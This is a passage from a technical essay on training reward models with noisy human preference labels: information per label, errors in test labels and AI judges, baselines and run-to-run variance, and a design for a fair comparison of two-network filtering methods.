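CIFAR-N also includes a "worst" set, in which 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. For each image, the researchers picked a wrong label if any of the three workers had given one. This required the true labels, and no real group of annotators would produce such a dataset. If a single worker would mislabel an image 21% of the time, its label in the worst set is wrong half the time. The sets that use one worker's labels are more realistic, and their noise rates are closer to the estimates for preference data.

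Wei, Zhu and colleagues found consistent performance gaps between training with human label noise and training with artificial noise that depends only on the class. Networks also memorised the two kinds differently, and the researchers concluded that human noise is harder to handle. *NoiseBench* reports a similar result for text, where pretrained models began fitting real errors immediately. Experiments that flip labels at random therefore probably overstate how well these methods would handle human mistakes.

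Researchers could run a similar test on preference data with MultiPref. They could train on one crowdworker's labels and treat a label as wrong when both of the pair's expert annotators chose the other response. None of the two-network studies discussed here did this. CRM's test on HelpSteer3 used human labels without added flips, but it didn't measure how many of the wrong labels CRM removed.

Expert labels would be a weaker standard than the original CIFAR labels, because experts may share the crowdworkers' biases and the pairs they agree on are probably easier than average.

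### How much a label tells the network

A label that chooses between two responses carries less information than one that chooses among ten classes. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each response is equally likely to be better and a share ε of labels is flipped at random, a preference label carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

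bits about which response is better. The same kind of calculation gives the figures for ten equally common classes:

| Type of label | Noise rate | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, symmetric noise | 20% | 1.97 bits |
| Ten classes, symmetric noise | 50% | 0.74 bits |
| Two responses | 0% | 1.00 bit |
| Two responses | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Two responses | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| Two responses | 40% | 0.03 bits |

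A photograph label with 50% noise carries more than twice as much information as a preference label with 20% noise, because its errors are spread over nine other classes. A preference dataset would need about 130,000 pairs at 20% noise, or about 1.3 million at 40%, to carry as much label information as 50,000 such photographs.

These figures don't translate directly into difficulty. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model that already encodes a lot about good answers, so it may need fewer bits than a network that starts from random weights. The total number of bits can also mislead. With ten classes and 45% pair noise, a label carries 2.33 bits, but 2.32 of them only narrow the ten classes down to two. Less than 0.01 bits remain to decide between those two, which is less than a preference label carries at 40% noise. Success at 45% pair noise is therefore more relevant to preference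 data than success at 50% symmetric noise.

### When the test labels are wrong too

Image researchers usually test on clean labels, whereas held-out preference pairs contain the same kinds of error as the training pairs. If a model is truly right on a share a of pairs, and a share ε of the test labels is flipped at random, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model would score only 75%. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 65%, because the model and the label are both right on 60% of pairs and both wrong on another 5%.

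A developer can reverse the formula to estimate the true accuracy, but the estimate depends heavily on ε. A score of 65% means a true accuracy of 72% if 16% of the test labels are wrong, 80% if 25% are, and 87.5% if 30% are.

Random errors in the test labels don't change which of two models scores higher on average, but they halve the gap when a quarter of the labels are wrong. If the two models choose different responses on 20% of pairs, about 2,000 clean test pairs are enough for a two-point gain to equal two standard errors. Detecting the same gain at that level with the noisy labels takes about 8,000 pairs. Under these conditions, a developer could also tune settings such as λ on noisy labels, given enough of them.

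Shared biases are worse, because they can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example, annotators always choose the longer answer, and suppose that answer is better in 80% of pairs. A model that always picks the longer answer scores 100% on their labels, although it is right only 80% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time, both when the longer answer is better and when the shorter one is, scores 77%. Two networks that filter out the labels contradicting this bias would score higher on held-out pairs while getting worse at picking the better answer.

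### AI judges as evaluators

To avoid noisy human labels, many studies have a language model such as GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers. A judge's random errors have the same effect as wrong test labels. If the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, a method that truly wins 60% of comparisons appears to win 56%. With 300 prompts, as in CRM's tests with DPO, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about three percentage points.

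A judge can also favour one method unfairly. If it tends to choose long answers and one method produces longer ones, that method wins too often, and adding more prompts doesn't correct this. Researchers can check for this by having people judge a sample of the same comparisons. They need to check which method the judge's errors favour as well as how many there are, because errors that mostly favour one method can make the ranking wrong.

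The test is partly circular when the judge also produced the training labels. *ROPO*, for example, used GPT-4 to judge models trained on GPT-4's UltraFeedback labels, some of which had been flipped. This is a reasonable way to measure whether training can overcome the flipped labels and recover GPT-4's preferences, including any bias toward its own style, but it gives little evidence about what people prefer.

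### Baselines and repeated runs

Training two networks takes more computation than training one, which may explain part of their advantage. In their 2021 paper on fine-tuning with Co-teaching, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary network on ANIMAL-10N for 100 epochs and reached 79.4%. Two such networks, each fine-tuned with Co-teaching for another 30 epochs, reached 82.2% when the researchers averaged their predictions. The pair used 2.6 times as many epochs in total, so for a fair comparison, a baseline of two averaged ordinary networks would need the same extra training. Reward models could also be compared with a single larger model, and CRM is unusual in including that comparison.

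The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of method. At 50% symmetric noise on MNIST, Han and colleagues used a nine-layer convolutional network and reported 79.6% accuracy for F-correction and 91.3% for Co-teaching. Wei and colleagues used a simple two-layer network and found the reverse order, with 92.7% for F-correction and 89.8% for Co-teaching. Both papers averaged five runs, and within each paper the spread between runs was much smaller than the difference between the papers. Repeating runs with the same network doesn't show how much the results would change with a different one.

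Repeated runs are still necessary, because some methods occasionally fail badly. In the JoCoR paper's MNIST test at 80% noise, Co-teaching+'s scores had a standard deviation of 14.7 points. Readers can learn little about such a method from an average over five runs unless the researchers also report the individual scores.

Studies of reward models often report a single run. Afsharrad and colleagues moved preference ratings by one level for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels, and got RewardBench scores of 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6%, respectively. The score was highest when they changed every label. If this kind of noise does little harm, most of the variation is chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points per run.

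Based on this rough estimate from four runs, a two-point gain might take about five runs of each method to stand out by two standard errors. CRM's peer selection beat its ordering step by 0.8 points at 40% noise, and confirming a gap of that size might take about 28 runs of each.

### A fair test

A better experiment would start from a preference dataset with several labels per pair, some of them from experts. For each training pair, the researchers would keep one crowdworker's label at random and set the experts' labels aside. They would then design the comparison as follows:

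1. Make a second training set by flipping the experts' labels at random, at the rate at which crowdworkers contradict them. Comparing the two sets would show whether a method handles human errors as well as artificial ones.
2. Make each method estimate its own noise rate from the same small sample of relabelled pairs. Repeat the runs with τ at half and 1.5 times that estimate.
3. Give every method the same number of tuning attempts and the same checked labels. Choose the stopping point with those labels too.
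4. Compare Co-teaching, Co-teaching+ and JoCoR with a single model that selects its own pairs, a loss correction such as rDPO, two ordinary models with averaged predictions, and one larger model. Match the total computation, including the tuning runs.
5. Run a small pilot to measure the variation between seeds, and use it to set the number of runs. Use at least two base models, and publish every score.
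6. Test on pairs where the experts agree, and report separate results for pairs where the shorter answer is better and for rare topics. Alongside label precision, report the share of correct labels that each method keeps, because a filter can reach high precision by keeping only easy pairs.
7. Train language models with the resulting reward models, and have people compare a sample of their answers without knowing which method produced them.

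Pairs on which the experts disagree should be evaluated separately, because neither choice is clearly an error. For these pairs, the researchers could ask a larger group of people to choose, then measure how closely each reward model's predicted probabilities match the split in the group's choices. A method that removes sincere minority choices would then score worse, even if it does well on pairs where the experts agree.
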